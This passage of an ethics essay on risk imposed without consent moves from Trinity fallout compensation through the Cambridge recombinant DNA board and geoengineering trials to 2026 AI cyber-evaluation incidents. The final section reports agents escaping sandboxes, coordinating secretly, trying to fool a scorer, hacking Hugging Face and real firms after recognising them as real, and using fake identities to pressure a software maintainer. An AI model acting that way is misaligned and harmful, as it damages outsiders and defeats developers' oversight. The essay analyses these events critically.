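| Thyroid | 80 to 530 | 3.6% to 20% |
| Other solid cancers, except most skin cancers | 210 to 460 | 0.12% to 0.25% |
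| Leukaemia (most types) | up to 10 | 0.02% to 0.31% |

Researchers attributed between 17 and 58 per cent of thyroid cancers in the five worst-affected counties to Trinity. These figures depend on people's memories of their diets seventy years earlier, and on risk estimates from populations exposed in other ways. They also leave out other possible harms. Tucker and Alvarez reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that New Mexico's infant death rate, which had been falling, rose in 1945. The timing is worrying, but a statewide rate cannot show that fallout caused the rise.

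### Eighty years to compensation

People who lived downwind of the later tests in Nevada sued the government, but in 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the government was immune. Congress responded in 1990 with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which apologised to them and offered $50,000 to those who developed certain cancers after living in parts of Utah, Nevada and Arizona. People who had taken part in atmospheric tests on site, including Trinity, could claim $75,000, but New Mexicans who had lived downwind of Trinity could claim nothing.

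In 2023 and again in March 2024, the Senate voted to include New Mexico, but the House did not take up the second bill, and the programme expired that June. Congress revived and expanded it in a budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025, nearly eighty years after the test.

New Mexicans can now receive a single payment of $100,000 if they were in the state for at least a year between 24 September 1944 and 6 November 1962 and later developed a listed disease, such as leukaemia or cancer of the thyroid, breast, lung or colon. Close relatives can claim for someone who has died. The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. Because of inflation, $100,000 bought less in 2025 than $50,000 did in 1990, when Congress offered that amount to people downwind of the Nevada test site.

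The eligibility dates also cover fallout from the Nevada tests, so they don't closely match exposure to Trinity. Someone who moved to New Mexico in 1955 can qualify, but a child who spent only the summer of 1945 there cannot.

### Whether payment can replace consent

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asks why we should forbid people to violate one another's rights if they fully compensate their victims. Full compensation leaves a person no worse off, in her own judgment, than if the violation had never happened. Nozick thinks such compensation is not enough to justify an act like assault. People would live in fear of attack even if they were sure of being paid, and an attacker who covered only the victim's losses would keep all the gains, when she could have bargained for a share.

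Many risky acts are different, because nobody knows in advance who will be hurt and bargaining with everyone would cost too much. So Nozick is willing to permit some of them if whoever imposes the risk compensates the victims. This is an attractive answer to the paralysis problem. A driver with good insurance does not need every pedestrian's consent, because anyone he hits will be compensated.

Trinity gives the idea much less support. A payment that arrives decades late does not leave anyone as well off as before. At 3 per cent interest, $100,000 in 2025 is worth about $15,000 in 1960, and someone who fell ill that year had to pay her medical bills at the time. Because of the delay, compensation also had no effect on the decision. If the project had expected to pay for each cancer, it might have built a taller tower or moved families away. Later taxpayers paid instead, including some of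 the people the test had exposed.

Compensating only victims also requires knowing who they are. By Cahoon and colleagues' estimates, the chance that Trinity caused a New Mexican's cancer is between 1 in 800 and 1 in 400 for the other solid cancers in the table. American civil courts usually require claimants to show that a cause is more likely than not, which almost none of them could do, even though the test probably gave hundreds of people cancer. Congress avoided the problem by requiring only residence and a diagnosis. That is probably the fairest rule available, but reaching the victims this way means also paying many people whom Trinity never harmed.

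Many of the people the test harmed are dead. Money may help a widow or a grandchild and may acknowledge a wrong, but it cannot make the person who died as well off as she would have been without the test. A defender of Nozick could propose paying everyone who would be exposed before the test, for the risk itself. People would then be paid while they were alive, and nobody would have to prove what caused a cancer. But a government that can find people, explain the danger and pay them can also ask whether they accept the risk, and offer to move those who don't.

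Nozick's point about fear also gives an odd result here. New Mexicans did not fear the fallout beforehand because nobody had told them about it, but secrecy should not make a risk easier to justify. Nozick could give the good answer that people would be afraid if they knew their government was free to endanger them secretly and pay later, but that answer counts against the Trinity test.

If the test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to pay or receive compensation. Taken strictly, a rule that allows a risk only when someone could compensate for the harm would forbid even the smallest chance of such a disaster. The physicists could defend running that risk only if their calculation showed that it was practically zero.

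## Public decisions on gene research in Cambridge and on solar geoengineering

The Trinity physicists could not have held a public debate about their test without revealing the bomb. In peacetime a government can usually ask people before exposing them to a danger, but it then has to decide what to do when some say no.

Sven Ove Hansson sees a dilemma in applying informed consent outside the clinic, to dams, factories and town planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that informed consent gives a single patient or research participant a veto, even though she is no expert. If everyone affected by a dam had a veto, one person could stop it, but without a veto, the people who object have not given informed consent, even if the builders consulted them.

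Hansson has two further objections. The first is that builders often cannot list everyone a project will affect, so they would not know whom to ask. The second, which he thinks matters most, is that consent comes late in a decision. A patient accepts or refuses the treatment her doctor proposes, but people living near a planned factory may want a say in where it goes, or whether the town should use the land for something else.

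The philosopher Jukka Varelius defends collective informed consent against the objection about vetoes. He thinks a veto is sometimes appropriate in a group decision, and that otherwise each person's power should depend on how much she has at stake. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes on a power plant that would slightly lower heating bills for 900 of them and damage the health of the other 100. If everyone votes for their own interests, the plant wins by 900 to 100. If a threat to someone's health counts twelve times as much as a lower bill, it loses by 1,200 to 900. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby defend a similar rule for elections, under which a vote's weight depends only on how much the decision affects the voter's interests.

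This seems fairer than counting everyone equally, but somebody has to choose the weights. If a threat to health counts eight times as much as a lower bill, the plant is approved by 900 to 800, and the people who will breathe its fumes have still not agreed to them. Varelius's proposal therefore avoids the dilemma only by giving up the veto in many cases, and the veto is much of what makes a patient's consent valuable. The proposal is easier to defend as a form of collective authorisation, which binds even those who disagree, but its defenders then have to explain why the losers should accept the result.

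### Cambridge, 1976–77

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary pause. Two years later some Harvard biologists objected to the university's plan to convert a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for such work at P3, the third of four levels of physical containment.

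The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked Harvard so much that he had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. He called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, the day the National Institutes of Health released its first safety guidelines for the research. Protesters carried signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". Cambridge Day reports that councillors asked scientists whether the risk was zero, and that the scientists' answers about probabilities did not reassure people. Nobel laureates were on both sides.

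In July the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at P3 and P4, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) complied. The council later extended the moratorium by three months and then by another 30 days.

The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In his letter to the council, published by the City of Cambridge (1976), he explained how he chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists. The city had become involved because scientists disagreed, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. Many residents also worried that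 the scientists controlling the experiments had a stake in them.

Sullivan appointed nine residents instead. They included the city's health commissioner, a businessman and former mayor, a former councillor, a structural engineer, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, and a nun who worked for a local hospital. None had experience of biological research. They had to decide whether research at P3 might harm public health "within the City".

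The board met twice a week for about four months. Its hearings were rather like a jury trial, with arguments from both sides. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours. It concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions.

Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the board's "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, was also impressed, though he thought one precaution was strict enough for P4. That precaution required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. The board's chairman, the former mayor Daniel Hayes, replied that it added some safety and gave researchers little trouble.

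On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. It made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. Laboratories had to write a safety manual, train all staff, test new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to detect whether the bacteria were living in workers' intestines. They also had to report unusual illnesses among staff to the health commissioner. A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect laboratories. The ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than P3 with the weakened bacteria. The city could fine a laboratory $200 for each day it broke the rules, or close it.

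Vellucci had proposed a complete ban that evening and lost. He then voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

### Whether residents were fit to decide

People still disagree about whether a board like this should decide such questions. In the podcast *Risky Science and Public Consent*, Borel and Rothschild asked the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk and Alta Charo, the bioethicist who worried that rich countries would get most of the benefit from influenza research. Pamuk wants randomly chosen citizens to hear experts argue against one another and then vote, with a ban among the options. Charo says people have asked her whether a bite from a genetically engineered mosquito could turn them into mosquitoes. She would let the public say how much it values a benefit and how much risk it will tolerate, and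 leave the technical judgement to experts appointed through democratic means.

A theorem published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785 helps show where they disagree. It applies when a group votes on a question that has a right answer and each member judges independently. Adding members then makes the majority more likely to be right only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority in a group of nine will be right about 73 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. If each has a 40 per cent chance, those figures fall to about 27 per cent and 2 per cent.

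Charo's mosquito story suggests that on some technical questions they are not. A hundred hours of testimony and deliberation probably made the Cambridge board much better judges than a random crowd, though its members were not independent in Condorcet's sense, since they all heard the same witnesses. Cambridge Day reports that the side favouring the research, which included two famous universities, had the more polished argument. The existing data also supported that side. George Church, a geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard, complains that almost all of the debate concerned accidents and hardly anyone considered deliberate misuse.

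The theorem does not apply to the other part of the question, how much danger the research was worth. The biochemists had no special expertise on that, and Pamuk seems right that people's values should affect the answer. The board handled the two parts rather well. It took most of its technical rules from the NIH and other experts, but residents decided whether to allow the research in their city under those rules.

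### Whom the decision could bind

Resnik appeals to democracy to justify risks to people outside a laboratory, which he calls "'consent' of the governed", putting "consent" in inverted commas himself. Cambridge is a good case for his view because the council stopped the work before deciding, residents heard both sides in public, and the city had the power to refuse and to enforce its conditions.

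A resident who wanted a total ban has still not consented to the risk, but the city can give her good reasons to respect the decision. She had the same vote for the council as her neighbours, the board listened to people who agreed with her, and the council can change the law if she persuades enough voters. The councillors who voted for the research also live in the city and face much the same danger. These reasons would be much weaker if the majority had put a dangerous laboratory where an accident would harm only a poor district. Shared exposure is therefore some evidence that a public decision is fair, although it could not justify the Trinity physicists in deciding for everyone else.

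The risk to people in neighbouring towns is harder to justify. An escaped bacterium could cross the Charles River into Boston, whose residents had no vote. A Boston councillor attended the final meeting in Cambridge, but only as Vellucci's guest. Refusing the research might not have protected the neighbours either, and could have moved the risk to another town that had no say. Barbara Ackerman, who steered the ordinance through the council, argued that the city could not stop the research, because scientists who could not use their laboratories would work "in their basements in Belmont", the next town.

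Eight other cities and two states passed their own laws on DNA research, but scientists feared a confusing mixture of local restrictions, according to Time's *Doomsday*, and many people expected Congress to legislate. A national law would have represented Cambridge's neighbours in Boston and Belmont, but it would also have reduced the influence of people who lived next door to the laboratory and given people abroad no representation. Cambridge had about 100,000 residents in a world of about four billion. If an experiment could have started a pandemic, the council represented about one in 40,000 of the people in danger, and Congress about one in 20.

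Recombinant DNA has caused no known public health crisis in Cambridge or elsewhere, and about 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in the city. This suggests that the board judged the danger well. But Belmont residents still had no vote in 1977, and their claim to one would have been stronger if the danger had been greater.

### A laboratory in Kansas and mosquitoes in Florida

Resnik's own example of a laboratory decision went less well for local people. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government wanted more laboratories to study dangerous diseases. The Department of Homeland Security first proposed upgrading one on Plum Island, New York, to biosafety level 4, the highest. It dropped the idea after Senator Hillary Clinton and a local congressman objected, and chose Manhattan, Kansas, because it was far from large populations and close to a university. Kansas politicians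 lobbied for the laboratory, which was expected to bring 400 jobs. It opened in 2023 at a cost of $1.25 billion.

Many residents of Manhattan, Kansas, feared that an accident would devastate the region's livestock. They raised this at public meetings and complained to their representatives, but Resnik finds it unclear whether this achieved anything except delay. The department and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also disagreed about how likely an accident was. Officials heard the residents' objections, but the decision belonged to a federal department whose leaders would mostly be far from any outbreak. In Cambridge, by contrast, the residents who held the hearings could recommend a ban to the city council, which had the power to impose it. The City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Biosafety Regulation* (2022) goes further than the 1977 ordinance and does not permit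 any work in the city that needs a level 4 laboratory.

Elected politicians took part in both decisions, so Resnik's standard must require more than a democratic choice. He also wants officials to disclose the risks and discuss them with the public, but it is hard to say how much discussion is enough. One reasonable test is whether local people could have changed the result. New York's representatives could and did change it, while Kansas's representatives wanted the laboratory.

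In Florida, a small community did change the result. From 2009 a mosquito control agency and the company Oxitec planned to release genetically modified male mosquitoes, whose offspring would die young, to reduce the numbers of a species that carries dengue and Zika. Voters in the surrounding county approved a trial in 2016, but voters in Key Haven, the proposed site, did not. The company went elsewhere. A petition against the trial had attracted 165,000 signatures, far more than the number of local residents.

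Key Haven's refusal was effective because the trial could be held elsewhere. When an outvoted minority lives in a distinct area, the best solution is to let it decide for that area, even if the wider public has said yes. Moving a project helps only if its effects stay where people have agreed to them. Commentators have nonetheless criticised the process in Key Haven because Oxitec and environmental groups both campaigned hard, and the agency mostly lectured residents instead of talking with them.

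### Harvard's balloon

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins roughly ten kilometres up. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world was about half a degree Celsius cooler for a year or so. The method would not remove the greenhouse gases that cause warming. According to the Planetary Security Initiative's *Hacking the planet* (2025), by two legal scholars, it might cool the planet too much, or alter rainfall far from where the particles were released, with more floods or droughts.

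A Harvard team led by Frank Keutsch designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study the particles in the air. A balloon would have risen about 20 kilometres, released between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of a mineral dust, probably calcium carbonate, and flown back through the plume to measure it. Before that, the team planned a flight in June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test the balloon and its instruments without releasing any dust.

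In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents organisations of the Indigenous Saami people in Finland, Norway, Russia and Sweden, joined Swedish environmental groups in writing to demand that the Harvard team cancel its planned balloon flight. They complained that the team had arranged the flight without consulting the Saami, the Swedish government or the Swedish public. They also argued that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and might weaken efforts to stop burning fossil fuels. That spring the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon, withdrew, and the project's advisory committee recommended a delay for public discussion in Sweden. In March 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment had ended. The team had not released any dust.

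The cancelled flight posed almost no danger to people in Kiruna. Even the later experiment would have used at most 2 kilograms of material. Cooling the Earth noticeably would probably take at least a million tonnes a year, about 500 million times as much. On McCarthy's measure, the burden of the test would have been tiny, and requiring everyone's consent to a burden that small would also rule out launching weather balloons.

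The stronger objection concerns what the test might lead to. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Pak-Hang Wong reports two versions. Research may take money and attention from cutting emissions, and it may create an "institutional momentum" that makes deployment harder to refuse. If so, people who would bear the risks of deployment have a stake in the first flight, although it does not endanger them. Wong quotes the philosopher Kyle Whyte, who thinks that if early research risks giving others great control over Indigenous people's basic needs and ways of life, it requires a consent process that follows those people's own laws and customs.

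This argument depends on how likely research is to lead to deployment, and the history of SCoPEx suggests that it may never do so. Research could also show that the method is too dangerous to use. The team therefore did not need consent from everyone whom solar geoengineering might one day affect, but it should have talked to the Saami before booking the launch, because that would have been easy.

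The Saami Council had no legal veto, so the cancellation only resembles Hansson's first possibility, in which one refusal stops a project. The launch company and the advisory committee made their own decisions in response to pressure, and no public body authorised or prohibited the experiment. A better-funded company with its own balloons could have ignored the letter.

Planetary Security Initiative describes how start-ups already sell credits for sending up balloons of sulphur dioxide. In spring 2025, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the government set up in 2023, approved funding for outdoor trials. Its directors allocate the money. The agency is exempt from freedom of information law and can pay for experiments abroad. The legal scholars fear that researchers will look for places with weaker rules, far from people in the West who might object. Ackerman similarly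 expected scientists to look to Belmont for weaker rules.

### Consent to a project nobody can leave

Janet Parker might have found a job in another building if she had known about the smallpox, but nobody could move away from a project that altered the whole climate. Wong examines three kinds of consent to see whether any could make such a project legitimate.

Under the Oxford Principles, a set of guidelines for governing geoengineering, researchers should ideally obtain explicit consent, the kind a patient gives by saying yes, from everyone their work affects. This may be possible for a small test with identifiable neighbours. For deployment, Wong thinks it is practically impossible to ask everyone, and implausible that they would all agree. Their consent would also be defective, because scientists cannot tell people much about deeply uncertain effects, and a person who cannot opt out is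 hardly choosing freely. This is the most extreme form of Hansson's dilemma, because about eight billion people could each veto deployment.

Under implied consent, people's behaviour counts as evidence of what they agree to. Someone could argue that people already accept technologies as risky as solar geoengineering, or that the wages and prices they accept reveal how much risk they will bear. Starr reasoned this way from accident statistics. Wong replies that the inference requires an objective measure of whether two technologies are equally risky, which nobody has for solar geoengineering because nobody knows the probabilities. The inference also assumes that people's values stay the same over time and that the values they show in the market apply to the climate. Anyone who claimed to know these values could then decide for everyone without consulting them.

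Driving and flying do not imply consent to solar geoengineering. People who drive and fly know that they are warming the planet, but this shows at most that they tolerate one cause of warming, not that they would accept a second intervention, with different victims, to offset the first. Staying on Earth does not imply consent either, because no one has the option of leaving.

Hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions, works better because nobody has to collect it. In John Rawls's ideal version, rational people choose principles under conditions designed to make the choice fair. In a less ideal version, the test is what people would accept given real inequalities of power and money. Wong thinks this less ideal version may suit geoengineering better, because real governments would make the decision.

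Ronald Dworkin raised the classic objection that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. If people would accept a scheme because it is fair, then its fairness is what justifies it, and one could appeal to that directly. Wong adds that people hold reasonable but incompatible views about how to live, and altering the climate could bear on all of these views. Suppose a programme would probably keep an island above the sea but had a small chance of weakening the monsoon that a farmer in another country depends on. A designer who assumes that reasonable people mainly want to avoid the worst outcome still has to decide whose worst outcome is worse. The farmer and an islander could each say that a reasonable person would agree with them.

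Hypothetical consent is most defensible as a way to rule out unfair schemes. If no reasonable farmer would accept a scheme that risked her harvest without compensation, the scheme is probably unfair. A scheme that a reasonable farmer would accept may be fair, but it still lacks the consent of the actual farmers it puts at risk.

Wong argues that which of the three people prefer depends on their political ideals, and he does not choose among them himself. Those who favour direct participation tend to demand explicit consent, while supporters of representative democracy may be satisfied if people would consent to the institutions that make the decision. He therefore thinks critics are too quick to call geoengineering undemocratic merely because nobody can opt out. His criticism is fair, since nobody can opt out of a national law on air pollution either. But a country that passes such a law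 usually has a parliament where the people affected have representatives.

David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer, whom Wong discusses, would accept a decision about geoengineering from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. No existing body could plausibly provide this collective authorisation on a world scale. States could not even agree at the UN Environment Assembly to set up an expert panel. The Planetary Security Initiative suggests a global citizens' assembly, which could inform governments but not bind them, or the UN Security Council, which can bind them. But only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have a veto there, so neither Pakistan nor a Pakistani farmer has one. Anyone who makes public support a condition for building superintelligent AI will face the same problem, because there is no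 world public that can decide.

### When a refusal might not count

A project might need fewer people's agreement if some refusals do not deserve respect. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) dispute the common view that solar geoengineering must not proceed without the consent of states and their citizens. They argue that others may override a refusal when the people refusing are primary contributors to the emissions behind the climate crisis.

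The argument roughly runs as follows:

- P1: Solar geoengineering would address a crisis that emissions have caused.
- P2: People who are primarily responsible for a crisis lose the authority to block a response to it.
- Conclusion: Others may override the refusal of the primary emitters.

P2 has some force. If a man carelessly sets his neighbour's house on fire, he cannot forbid the fire brigade to cross his garden. Similarly, if low-lying countries wanted to cool the planet and could do so safely, it would be strange for a country that grew rich on coal to stop them on the grounds that it had not consented.

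But causing a danger does not oblige someone to accept every response to it. The fire brigade may cross the man's garden, but it may not demolish his house if a hose would put out the fire. A large emitter could reasonably refuse geoengineering and insist on cutting its emissions instead, though its refusal would deserve more attention if it actually cut them. The description "primary contributors" also fits states much better than citizens. The United States has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, but an American child has emitted very little and would live under the altered climate for the longest time.

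The argument also does not address the most difficult refusals. The farmer who depends on the monsoon and most of her neighbours may have contributed almost nothing to the problem, so P2 gives nobody a reason to override her. If Pacaol and Tumulak are right, a coalition of poor countries may proceed without the permission of rich ones, but rich countries still need some justification for endangering poor ones. The argument therefore weakens the claim that everyone must agree, but it does not secure the agreement of those with the best reason to object.

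### People who are not yet born

Roughly 130 million children are born each year, so a fifty-year programme of solar geoengineering would affect about 6.5 billion people who did not exist when it began, not far short of the number now alive. None of them could vote on it or refuse it. Wong notes that a requirement of explicit consent is impossible to meet if it includes them. Varelius's weighted votes might give their interests great weight, but other people would have to cast those votes.

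A climate programme would also affect who is born, because it would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone born in 2090 might dislike the climate she inherited, but without the programme she would probably never have been born, so it is hard to ask whether she would have agreed to it in advance. We can still ask which policy would leave people in 2090 better off, whoever they are, but that is a question about benefit and fairness rather than consent.

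Future people have consented to neither solar geoengineering nor global warming, so their lack of consent does not favour doing nothing. It does give the present generation a reason to prefer decisions that later ones can change. Cambridge's ordinance allowed for changes to its rules, and a later council could repeal it, so a child born in the city in 1977 could help to overturn it as an adult. Stopping solar geoengineering would be much harder. If greenhouse gases had continued to build up while the particles offset their effect, a later generation that stopped the releases would face several decades' worth of warming within a few years.

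## AI safety tests that reached outside organisations in 2026

Cambridge's ordinance allowed genetic experiments only in laboratories that met containment standards. AI companies also rely on containment when they test whether their models can break into computer systems. They usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers where the model can attack practice targets. In 2026 several tests affected real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

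The systems tested were AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Testers often switch off the filters that stop commercial models from helping with cyberattacks, so they can measure what the model could do without them. Outsiders then depend mostly on the sandbox for protection.

### Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people. On 16 July 2026 the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose system it was.

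Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and separate from one another, but they got around both restrictions from 8 July.

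METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Some agents described the attack in their recorded reasoning as outside the scope of their task, but joined in anyway. The attack did not improve their scores, because the scorer never made the check they were trying to beat.

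The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. According to a statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern tests of this kind, though they also read records of some search queries. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire outside specialists and report the attack to the police. It advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used four accounts on four other services.

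OpenAI had some warning. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

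### Three organisations and a software maintainer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which models broke into three outside organisations. The test environment, supplied by the contractor Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told the models that the environment had no internet connection and that everything in it was simulated.

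In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning eventually identified the company as real, but the attack continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to go further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it was able to contact had not detected the intrusions.

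The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models from several developers, found a different problem that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond what the test allowed, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says several cases came close to causing it.

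No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had not expected them to use it against real people.

### Who had agreed to what

| Test | Developer | Evaluator | Outside organisation | Its users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ExploitGym | A test confined to its own systems, with reduced safeguards | None, since OpenAI ran the test itself | Hugging Face had not agreed to any test | They had not agreed to any test |
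| Anthropic, three exercises | A test with no internet connection and without the usual safeguards | Irregular had agreed to supply and help run the exercises | The three organisations had not agreed to any test | They had not agreed to any test |
| AISI, hacking exercise | Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI switch off their filters | AISI chose to allow internet access | GitHub had agreed to use that followed its terms | The maintainer had invited code from the public, but not a test |

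The case for implied consent is strongest in the last row, because anyone who runs a public software project expects strangers to send in code, some of which will be bad. But inviting contributions doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service.

The agents also used credentials that some Hugging Face users had left where anyone could find them. Leaving them there was careless, and perhaps those users accepted some danger by doing so, but they did not give OpenAI permission to use their accounts, just as Thomson's commuter did not give the mugger permission to rob her.

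Hugging Face's chief executive later said that the company was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration. Hugging Face may forgive OpenAI afterwards for any wrong involving its own servers, but it cannot do so on behalf of the people whose private datasets the agents opened.

### Permission that depends on containment

OpenAI's acceptance of the test's risk did justify something. The agents knocked out one of its internal services and later took control of a research cluster, and a company may gamble with its own machines. The reasoning behind a sandboxed test is roughly this:

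- P1: A developer may accept the risk of damage to its own systems.
- P2: The sandbox confines the damage to those systems.
- Conclusion: The developer may run the test without asking anyone else.

P2 was false once the agents reached the internet, so OpenAI's willingness to risk its own servers did nothing to justify the damage to Hugging Face's. Anthropic's acceptance covered even less. People consent to an act under a certain description, and Anthropic, which ordered its test, had agreed to one without an internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else had accepted the risk of the test that took place.

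Each test exposed outsiders to the risk of an escape from the moment it began, and the developer's consent never covered that risk. The test therefore needed some other justification, and a stronger one the more likely an escape was. This is true however the test turned out. A bad outcome does not by itself show that a careful experiment was wrong, just as a lucky one does not justify Russian roulette. When OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, agents had already reached the internet against the company's rules and taken over an internal service. OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but it had much less reason than before to trust the sandbox.

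Permission to work with smallpox inside Bedson's laboratory likewise did not cover its escape to Parker's studio. The AI tests called for more caution than the smallpox work in one respect, because ExploitGym rewards agents for getting past the defences of other software, whereas a virus does not try to escape. Many of ExploitGym's tasks also gave agents little chance of succeeding honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

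A small risk per run can add up over a testing programme. Anthropic's programme reached three organisations through six of its 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone deciding whether to start one more run might consider that risk negligible. Like a limit on the risk per car journey, a limit on the risk per run would not cap the total risk, which also depends on the number of runs.

AISI had chosen to give the agents internet access, so it cannot say that a boundary failed. It admits that it had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The maintainer had no part in that judgement. As a public body, AISI has a better claim to collective authorisation than a private company, but a general mandate to test AI models does not specify how much danger a stranger may face.

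### The developers' defence

Developers run these tests to protect the public. They need to know what a model can do before they release it, and a test with the safeguards switched on would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI expects other companies' models, including some that anyone can download, to have similar abilities soon. If so, finding out now what such models can do will make organisations like Hugging Face safer. On McCarthy's view, a benefit of this size could justify a small risk to people who had not consented.

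This defence is weaker for the Hugging Face attack than for the others, because the main model was a research prototype that the public would never have used. Testing it may still have taught OpenAI what its training methods produce, and some of OpenAI's staff were using the model. But the benefit to outsiders was less direct than it would be for a product about to go on sale.

A more serious problem is that the tests' benefit did not depend on leaving out precautions. Anthropic says that checking the internet connection beforehand and watching the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. Taking these precautions would probably have let both learn nearly as much with less danger to outsiders. The same was true of Uber when it tested cars with Volvo's emergency braking switched off. Safety and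 realism do conflict in some tests, since a human attacker would have internet access, but that supports controlled rather than unmonitored access.

The developers also point out that they intended none of this. Anthropic says its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but a company whose database the model opened has the same grounds for complaint in both cases.

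Their openness counts for more. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it found evidence linking its agents to the attack, and told the public the next day. Anthropic looked for incidents that the victims had not noticed, and AISI published a case in which it had found no harm. The outsiders could hardly have protected themselves, or complained to anyone, without knowing what had happened.

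### Pauses and outside investigators

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also delayed training runs for its most advanced models, restricted internet access and expanded monitoring of agents' reasoning. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent while it runs.

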